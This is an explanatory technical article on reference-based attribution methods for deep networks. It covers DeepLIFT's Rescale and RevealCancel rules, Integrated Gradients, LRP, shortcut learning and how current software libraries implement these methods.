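# Reference-based attribution for deep networks: explaining single predictions and whole models

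## What reference-based attribution is for

Reference-based attribution methods explain a deep neural network's output by comparing the input with a second, chosen input, the reference. They divide the difference between the two outputs among the input's features, giving each feature a score. A doctor can use these scores to check which parts of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer can use them to look for faults in a model. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which passes differences backwards through the network layer by layer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from the reference to the input.

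### Networks, gradients and scores

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one or more numbers. For a photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, and for a DNA sequence, they record which of four letters is at each position. Layers of simple units called neurons connect the input to the output. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

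A classification network computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, using a sigmoid for two classes or a softmax for more.

An attribution is a score for each input feature giving its contribution to one output of the model. For an image, the scores form an attribution map. In a linear model, each score is simply the feature's coefficient times its value. Suppose a model estimates monthly rent as 300, plus 12 for each square metre, plus 50 for each balcony. For a flat of 40 square metres with one balcony, the estimate is 830, of which the area contributes 480 and the balcony 50. The remaining 300 is the constant. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on Integrated Gradients from the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, starts from this method and looks for its equivalent in a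 deep network.

A deep network has no single coefficient for each feature. The closest equivalent is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature moves slightly from its current value. Multiplying each rate by the feature's value gives a score called gradient times input. In a linear network, this score equals the feature's coefficient times its value, but in a nonlinear network it can be badly misleading.

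### Where the gradient fails

Sundararajan and colleagues give the simple example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has one feature and one ReLU. At x = 0, the ReLU returns 1, so the output is 0. The output rises with x until both reach 1. When x is above 1, the ReLU's input is negative, so it returns 0 and the output stays at 1.

Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and there is no other feature to credit. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero there. This is an example of saturation, where the output has stopped responding to a feature that helped produce it.

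Switching features off one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output is their sum, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each input looks irrelevant.

Large networks saturate too. The Google post uses the example of Inception, an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over the whole image, is 0.000046. The gradients also highlight pixels below a bridge that have no evident connection with the boat. When the post scales the photograph's brightness up from black, the output flattens after about a fifth of full brightness. The gradient is measured at full brightness, so it misses nearly all of the change in the output.

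Gradient times input can also change a feature's score sharply when the feature barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with one ReLU and a bias of −10, so that the output is ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output, the gradient and the score are all zero. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.01. An increase of 0.02 in the input has raised the score by about ten. The scores still add up to the output, but only because the bias receives a score of −10. In simulated DNA data, Shrikumar and colleagues found that this artefact could make gradient times input give undue importance to weak matches with a known sequence pattern.

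Comparing the input with a reference removes both faults. In each example, we can use x = 0 as the reference. Both functions return 0 there, so the change to explain is the function's output at the original input.

| Function | Input x | Output | Gradient times input | Output minus output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
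| ReLU(x − 10) | 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |

The last column doesn't depend on the slope at the input, so it doesn't vanish just because the function is flat there or become inflated by a kink. DeepLIFT applies the same subtraction inside the network. A neuron's difference-from-reference is its activation on the explained input minus its activation on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues divide a contribution by the difference-from-reference that produced it and call the result a multiplier, which is a finite-step counterpart of the derivative. In the last row of the table, the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001, while the gradient is 1.

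If an input has only one feature, a method attributes the whole difference in output to it. A method for inputs with thousands of features needs a rule for dividing the difference among them, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients use different rules. In both methods, the attributions sum to the output on the input minus the output on the reference, a property called completeness.

Completeness makes the choice of which output to explain important. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a logit equal to x₁ + x₂. Both features are zero in the reference, so the probability there is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost 1 and x₁ receives the whole rise of 0.5. If both features equal 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each feature receives only 0.25. x₁ now contributes twice as much to the logit but receives half the score. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore attribute the logit.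 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts the same convention.

### Every "because" needs a contrast

Besides repairing the gradient, the reference gives an explanation something to contrast with. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. They answer "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody states Q. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door if the alternative was leaving it closed, but not if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either.

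The review cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who don't accept that all explanation works this way. They hold that a plain question asked out of curiosity has no hidden contrast and calls for the whole causal chain. The dispute matters little for attribution, because a score that is a share of a difference can't be computed until someone chooses what to subtract. Even gradient times input has a reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. The reference is an input of all zeros, which the user gets without choosing it.

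Two attributions for the same prediction can differ and both be correct if they use different references, because each explains a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Against (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so x₂ receives 1 and x₁ receives 0.

Merrick and Taly (2019) show this effect on real data in *The Explanation Game*. They examined why a model that predicts whether borrowers will default gave one high-income applicant a score high enough for rejection. Averaged over comparisons with all applications, the applicant's credit score received an attribution of 0.00. Averaged over comparisons with accepted applications alone, it received 0.02, and income and debt rose from zero to 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts received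 the largest attribution in both cases. Someone who saw only the comparison with all applications would have concluded that credit score played no part in the rejection. A set of references used this way is called a reference distribution.

### One prediction, or the whole model

People use these methods either to explain a single prediction, such as one about a scan or a loan, or to describe what the model has learned overall. A hospital needs the overall description before it buys a diagnostic system, as does a biologist who hopes that a trained network has learned something true about DNA. Integrated Gradients explains single predictions, but according to Unofficial Google Data Science, it "does not directly offer any global understanding of the network". Dataset-level analysis combines the attributions of many inputs to describe the model's overall behaviour. Whether this works is a separate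 question from whether each attribution is sound.

People usually want such a description because they fear the network has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Suppose a fruit packer trains a network to tell bruised apples from sound ones. Staff photographed most of the bruised apples on a blue sorting tray and most of the sound ones on a grey conveyor belt, so a network that outputs "bruised" whenever the background is blue will get most of the training photographs right. The packer then tests it on a tenth of the photographs, set aside at random before training. Most of the bruised apples in that tenth also lie on blue trays, so the network passes. In use, every apple comes down the belt, and the network misses the bruised ones.

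Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) created a small example of this situation in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each solve the task, so a test set with the same layout can't show which rule the network uses. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

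A model that relies on a shortcut is also called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that such models persist because test data often contain the same accidental correlations as training data, as in the apple example.

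Researchers can measure how much a shortcut inflates a model's test score by planting the shortcut themselves. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog image above a random cat image, where 0.5 is guessing. The models reached 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was balanced in the test images. Models trained and tested with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89. Choosing between the two kinds of model by their scores on test images that matched their training images would therefore have favored the worse one.

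Further training can make a model rely more on a shortcut without changing its score. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) describes an eye-image model that was fine-tuned (trained further on a new task). On a small dataset, its AUROC stayed at about 0.83 after fine-tuning, but it relied more on the patient's age. On a larger dataset, fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the gain remained among eyes matched for age.

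### In the data, in the model, or from the data

Suppose someone discovers the blue trays. Three claims are now available, and people often slide from one to another:

- Blue backgrounds go with bruises in the packer's photographs.
- The network's output depends on the background.
- The network acquired that dependence from those photographs.

A feature can correlate with a model's decisions without affecting them. Merrick and Taly construct a hiring model for a removal company that accepts every man and rejects every woman. The model doesn't use lifting ability, but lifting ability correlates with its decisions because every good lifter in the data is a man. SHAP, a popular attribution method, has a formulation that fills in missing features according to the correlations in the data. For a man who lifts well, it gives sex and lifting equal credit, at 0.05 each, which hides the model's discrimination.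 A version that breaks the correlation gives lifting zero. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) treat explaining the model and explaining the data as legitimate aims, and the choice between them as dependent on the application. In an audit of a model, though, a nonzero score for a feature the model ignores is misleading.

A model can also use a pattern that its latest training data do not contain. Most practitioners fine-tune a network that someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, took models pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a tennis-ball class, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. Pasting a yellow circle onto CIFAR-10 images shifted the fine-tuned models' predictions. Models trained from scratch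 on CIFAR-10 did not show this sensitivity.

In a linear model, for example, each training step changes the weights only in directions that the new examples occupy, so any dependence on features absent from those examples stays unchanged. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that one flawed pre-trained model can pass its shortcut on to many later applications.

Finding the pattern in both the data and the model doesn't show where the model got it. If the packer started from a pre-trained network, that network may have been sensitive to blue before it was trained on the apples. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. The direct test is to change the data, train again and see whether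 the dependence goes away. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the influence of training examples data attribution and distinguishes it from feature attribution, which concerns only the input.

Feature attribution can therefore directly test only the claim that the model uses a pattern, and even for that claim a bright patch on an attribution map is weak evidence by itself. Clark and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs without watermarks, then showed them watermarked ones. Integrated Gradients and the four other methods they tried highlighted the watermark about as much as they did for models that had learned to exploit it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance of that region, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training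 explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues took absolute values of the scores, which discards the direction in which the watermark pushed each output, so signed scores might separate the models better. But many published maps show only magnitudes, and a reader could not have used those to tell the shortcut model from the clean one.

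## Computing contributions by propagating differences through the layers

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference and once on the input being explained, then subtracts each neuron's first activation from its second to get its difference-from-reference. A backward pass divides the output's difference among the neurons that feed the output, divides their shares among the neurons in the layer before, and continues until it reaches the input features. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features the input has.

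Shrikumar and colleagues require completeness at every layer. The contributions of any set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute the output must add up to the output's difference-from-reference.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Write Δx for a neuron's difference-from-reference and C(x, t) for its contribution to a later neuron t. The multiplier from x to t is

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

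Suppose inputs x₁, x₂, … feed a hidden layer y₁, y₂, …, which feeds an output z. The chain rule for multipliers takes each route from an input to the output, multiplies along it, and adds up the routes:

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z)

This rule has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so software can compute multipliers in much the same way as it computes gradients. The rule also preserves completeness. The inputs' contributions sum to Σᵢ m(xᵢ, z)Δxᵢ. Substituting the rule and summing over the inputs first gives Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z)Δyⱼ, which is the sum of the hidden layer's contributions. If that sum equals Δz, the inputs' contributions also sum to Δz.

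A neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function to it. DeepLIFT has separate rules for choosing the multipliers for these two steps.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers the weighted sum y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b is the same in both forward passes, so it cancels, leaving Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. DeepLIFT therefore never assigns a contribution to a bias, whereas gradient times input can.

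The Rescale rule covers a nonlinear function of one number, y = f(x), such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. With only one input there is nothing to divide, so x receives the whole of Δy and the multiplier is

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx = [f(x) − f(x⁰)] / (x − x⁰)

where x⁰ is the value of x on the reference. When x is very close to x⁰, both differences are tiny and the division becomes unstable. The ratio approaches the derivative there, so Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using the gradient instead.

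The network with a capped sum, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), shows both rules at work. At (1, 1) its gradient is zero. With (0, 0) as the reference, the two forward passes give these values:

| Quantity | On the reference (0, 0) | On the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − a − b | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from a to z is the weight, −1. The multiplier across the ReLU is −1/−2 = 0.5, and the multiplier from h to y is −1. The product of all three is 0.5. Since a rose by 1, it contributes 0.5, and b contributes 0.5 by the same calculation. The two contributions sum to 1, the full change in the output.

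The split is equal only because the inputs are equal. At (3, 1), z falls by 4 instead of 2, the ReLU's multiplier drops to 0.25, and the scores become 0.75 and 0.25. Either input alone would have raised the output to 1, but Rescale divides the credit in proportion to how much each one changed the sum.

### When inputs cancel: the RevealCancel rule

Rescale can be more seriously misleading when one input cancels another inside a neuron. A network with one ReLU can compute the smaller of two numbers:

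min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

At (1, 3), with reference (0, 0), the output is 1. The ReLU receives −2 and returns 0, the same as on the reference, so its multiplier is 0 and no credit passes back through it. Only the direct route from a to the output is left, so a receives 1 and b receives 0. At (3, 1), a receives 0 and b receives 1.

Yet both inputs matter, because the output would have been 0 if b had stayed at its reference value of 0. The large value of b kept the ReLU from cancelling a. Rescale doesn't capture this because it uses only the net change inside the neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues note that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also attribute the whole output to one input here.

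Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, keeps track of upward and downward pushes separately. It splits each neuron's difference into a positive part and a negative part, Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻. At a weighted sum, the Linear rule sends each term wᵢΔxᵢ to the positive part if the term is positive and to the negative part if it is negative, with multiplier wᵢ either way. (If an input's own two parts cancel exactly, so that Δxᵢ = 0, the rule sends half the weight to each side so that the credit doesn't disappear.) At a nonlinear function, RevealCancel then measures what each part does both before and after the other one arrives, and takes the average:

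Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The positive part gets the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative part gets Δy⁻/Δx⁻. Averaging over orders of arrival is the idea behind the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, which here are the positive and negative parts.

In the minimum network at (1, 3), the ReLU's input starts at 0, and its change has a positive part of 1, from a, and a negative part of −3, from b.

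- If the positive part arrives first, it raises the ReLU from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, the ReLU's input moves from −3 to −2 and the output stays at 0. The average effect is 0.5.
- If the negative part arrives first, nothing changes. If it arrives second, it lowers the ReLU from 1 to 0. The average effect is −0.5.

The multipliers are 0.5/1 = 0.5 and −0.5/−3 = 1/6, so a contributes 0.5 to the ReLU and b contributes −0.5. The output is a minus the ReLU, so a contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the output and b contributes −(−0.5) = 0.5.

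| Network | Input | Gradient times input | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| a − ReLU(a − b) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

RevealCancel corrects only for cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Inputs whose contributions have the same sign share one multiplier, so the capped sum at (3, 1) still gets uneven scores. Full Shapley values would be 0.5 each, since either input alone brings the output to 1.

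Rescale is the better choice in some cases. Many neurons act as detectors that fire only when their input passes a threshold, and anything below the threshold may be noise. Suppose a ReLU's input is −10 on the reference, and some features then push it up by 12 while others push it down by 6. The input becomes −4, so the ReLU still outputs 0. Rescale gives a multiplier of 0 and passes nothing back. RevealCancel credits the first group of features with 1 and the second with −1, because the upward push alone would have brought the input to 2. If the neuron outputs 0 because it detected nothing, those scores add noise to the attribution map.

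### Which output to start from

Shrikumar and colleagues start the backward pass at the logit instead of the probability, so that a strong feature keeps its score when another one is present. Their paper mistakenly describes the output of a sigmoid with a logit of 200 as "very close to 0", when it is very close to 1. The contributions it gives, 0.25 from each of two inputs, make sense only if the probability rises from 0.5 to 1.

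Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, an earlier paper on the method, gave a similar example without the slip.

With more than two classes, the logits bring a complication of their own. A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. A feature that adds 4 to every class's logit has no effect on the prediction, but would still score 4 for whichever class the user asked about. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

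C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ)

Subtracting each feature's mean contribution across the classes gives the feature that adds 4 to every class a score of 0. A feature that contributes 5, 2 and 2 to three classes has a mean of 3, so its scores become 2, −1 and −1. The scores for a class sum to the change in its logit minus the average change across all the logits. The difference between a feature's scores for any two classes does not change.

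The same correction can be built into the network's weights. For each neuron that feeds the softmax layer, the method in the 2016 paper takes the mean of the neuron's weights to all the classes and subtracts it from each of those weights. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives the corrected scores directly.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT wasn't the first method to pass scores backwards through the layers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a method, LRP for short, that divides the output itself instead of a difference in output. LRP gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed to its input. In the common ε-rule, neuron i receives

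Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ is the input to neuron j's nonlinear function and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The guiding principle, as stated in *What is relevant in a text document?*, is that the relevances in every layer should sum to the score of the class. But the bias bⱼ sits in the denominator and takes a share, so the features' scores can fall short of that total. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that DeepLIFT avoids this loss because the bias cancels when it takes differences.

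LRP looks quite unlike a gradient method. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that it can nevertheless be written as one, and so can DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. An ordinary gradient is a sum over all routes from a feature to the output, where each route multiplies the weights it passes and the slopes f′(z) of the nonlinear functions. The methods differ in what they put in place of the slope and in what they multiply the result by:

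| Method | Slope used at each nonlinear function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| LRP, ε-rule | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ |

The LRP slope is the DeepLIFT slope with z⁰ and f(z⁰) set to zero. LRP therefore implicitly uses a reference of zero at every neuron, regardless of the values the neuron would take on an all-zero input.

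LRP reduces to gradient times input if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, the denominator includes the bias and ε is negligible. This is because f(z)/z for a ReLU equals the gradient, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Shrikumar and colleagues derived the same result in 2016 but stated it for all piecewise linear functions, which is too broad. For example, a function that equals z between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger z has a gradient of 0 at z = 2, but f(z)/z is 0.5.

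For LRP to equal DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, the reference must be all zeros, every nonlinear function must return 0 at 0, and the network must have no biases. Every neuron's value on the reference is then zero. Koenen and Wright omit the condition on biases when they summarise this result, but it matters. In the capped-sum network, which has biases, LRP gives both inputs a score of 0 at (1, 1) and assigns the whole output to a bias, whereas DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5. The minimum network has no biases, so LRP, gradient times input and Rescale all give (1, 0). In a ReLU network without biases, Rescale with a zero reference is no better than the gradient method it was meant to replace.

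LRP works less well with functions that don't pass through the origin. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 at z = 0.01, so f(z)/z is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that these large ratios concentrated the attributions on a few pixels in sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits.

### How close DeepLIFT comes to Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient as the whole input moves from the reference to its final value. Rescale takes the average slope of each nonlinear function separately and multiplies these averages together. A product of averages generally isn't equal to the average of the products, so the two methods may give different results.

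Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients by setting random sets of features to zero and measuring the correlation between each set's summed attributions and the resulting change in output. For each set size, they drew 100 random sets per input, and they averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs from each dataset. The two methods performed almost alike on image classifiers and a simple text classifier, particularly when the models were small. This matters in practice because DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs many.

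The method failed on an LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences in which some neurons act as gates and multiply the activations of others. The Rescale rule doesn't cover products of two changing numbers, so Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary gradient there, and completeness no longer holds. In their example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), the output rises from 0 at a zero reference to 4 at (3, 2), but the method gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8.

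The 2016 paper had a rule that avoids this. For a product u × v, it sets the multiplier of u to the average of v's reference and actual values, and vice versa. In the example, both multipliers are 1 and each input receives 2, for a total of 4. The 2017 paper dropped the rule and listed recurrent networks as an open question, along with operations that take the maximum of several neurons.

### The experiments of 2017

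Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on two small problems. The first used handwritten digits from MNIST and a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for instance an 8 into a 3. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured success by how far this shifted the log-odds from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000 images.

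DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds most. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and going from 5 to 10 steps along its path didn't help. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation is uncommon in networks trained on MNIST. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the problem DeepLIFT was designed to solve, and RevealCancel's advantage probably comes from its handling of cancellation. The test also suits methods that use a reference of zeros, because erasing a pixel sets it back to the black background.

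For the second problem, the researchers simulated DNA and so knew which features ought to matter, which they did not for MNIST. GATA1 and TAL1 are proteins that bind to DNA at short characteristic patterns called motifs. The researchers generated random 200-letter sequences and inserted copies of the motifs. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. A network with three outputs learned to detect GATA1's motif, TAL1's motif, and the presence of both. The reference input had the background frequencies of the four letters at every position.

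Each test sequence contributes the five stretches that best match each motif, and each stretch's score is the sum of its letters' attributions. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores for the TAL1 output and low scores for the GATA1 output, with stronger matches scoring higher. For the output that requires both motifs, matches to either one should score high, and higher still when the two motifs occur together.

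- Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, gave TAL1 matches positive scores for the GATA1 output (the version tested multiplied it by the input's difference from the reference). It also failed to show that the two motifs worked together.
- Gradient times input jumped suddenly once a match reached a certain strength and hardly distinguished between the matches above it.
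- Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the output that requires both motifs. RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, corrected this.

The last failure resembles the minimum network, since an output that needs both motifs is limited by the weaker signal. But using RevealCancel in every layer introduced noise. The scores were cleanest with Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, so an inactive one may have received only noise.

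The best setting for the DNA network therefore differed from the best one for the digits. The researchers could recognise noise in the simulated DNA because they had planted the motifs themselves. Someone choosing between the rules for real data usually has no known correct answer to check against.

### What current software computes

Most current libraries offer only the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues' formulation makes that rule easy to implement, because a library can run the usual gradient code and replace the slope at each nonlinear function. Koenen and Wright explain that RevealCancel is hard to fit into code that handles each layer by itself, because it needs the positive and negative parts from the previous layer.

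The original authors' library, documented in Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, implements both rules. Its default for genomics is the mixture that worked best on the simulated DNA. But the lab tested the current version with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, which are several years old, and automatic conversion covers only some types of layer. For other models, Kundaje Lab points users to DeepExplain, Captum and DeepSHAP, none of which implements RevealCancel. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several references.

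Koenen and Wright's R package innsight also has both rules. It falls back to Rescale when another layer, such as batch normalisation, comes between the weighted sum and the nonlinear function. Koenen and Wright checked the package against the older libraries on 1,600 small untrained networks. The DeepLIFT scores mostly agreed to within a millionth, and the larger gaps, up to a thousandth, came from networks with saturated tanh functions.

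According to its *DeepLift* page, the PyTorch library Captum supports only Rescale, and RevealCancel will come in a later release. Captum uses a reference of zeros unless the user supplies another. PyHealth, a library for medical models, applies Rescale to functions that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. Koenen and Wright list innvestigate, zennit, Captum and their own package as options for LRP.

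Captum's source code now also handles operations on two changing inputs, such as products and minimums, by averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could change. As a result, DeepLIFT scores can depend on how a programmer wrote a function as well as on what it computes. For example, if a model calls PyTorch's minimum function at (1, 3) with a zero reference, the formula in the code gives contributions of (0.5, 0.5). If the model computes the same minimum as a − ReLU(a − b), the library applies Rescale to the ReLU and gives (1, 0).

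A more common problem is a nonlinear function that the library doesn't recognise. Many implementations keep a list of nonlinear layers and treat everything else as linear, so a custom layer can produce wrong scores without any warning. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates this with a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The network has one output for the total signal and another for its shape along the sequence. For the total, the attributions summed to the difference in output to within about a ten-millionth. For the shape, which was calculated using a custom layer, the sums were off by between 0.66 and 1.40. Adding the custom layer to the list removed the error.

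Anyone using these libraries can therefore easily check completeness, and tangermeme does so automatically, printing a warning when the error is large. The check detects errors in the total contribution but not in how it is divided among the inputs. For the minimum network, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both sum to 1, so both pass.

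## Computing contributions by integrating gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients (IG) needs no separate rules for each layer, only the gradient of the whole network. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to explain, x is the input and x′ is the reference. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives its average over the line. A feature's attribution is this average gradient times the feature's change from the reference, (xᵢ − xᵢ′), so a feature with the same value in the input and the reference gets zero.

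Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output at the point α on the line. All the features move at once, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). A ReLU has no gradient at its kink, but the proof needs only a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere.

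### The algorithm

A deep network rarely has an integral that anyone can write down, so software approximates it with a sum:

1. Choose a reference and a number of steps, m.
2. Build the m inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each one.
4. Average the m gradients for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's difference from the reference.
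6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m.

For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with the reference at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 until x reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the exact attribution of 1.

With five steps, the algorithm samples the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.4 and the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. With 100 steps, 49 samples fall before the kink and the 50th falls on it, where software usually sets the ReLU's gradient to 0, so the score is 0.98. With one step, the only sample is the input, so the score is gradient times input, which is 0.

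### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the contributions within 5% of the change in output, but their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They put this down to the network being highly nonlinear, which means its gradient can change a lot between neighbouring points on the line.

Later measurements vary just as widely. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) tested the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 photographs. The average gap was 71% of the change in output at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical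 Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) studied two models that predict properties of porous crystals. With 256 steps, the gap was within 5% in 96% of cases for one model and 98% for the other, and with 512 steps it was within 5% in over 99%. In the weather model studied in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), four steps recovered 99.42% of one temperature shift, but the paper recommends eight because the gap at four varied between cases.

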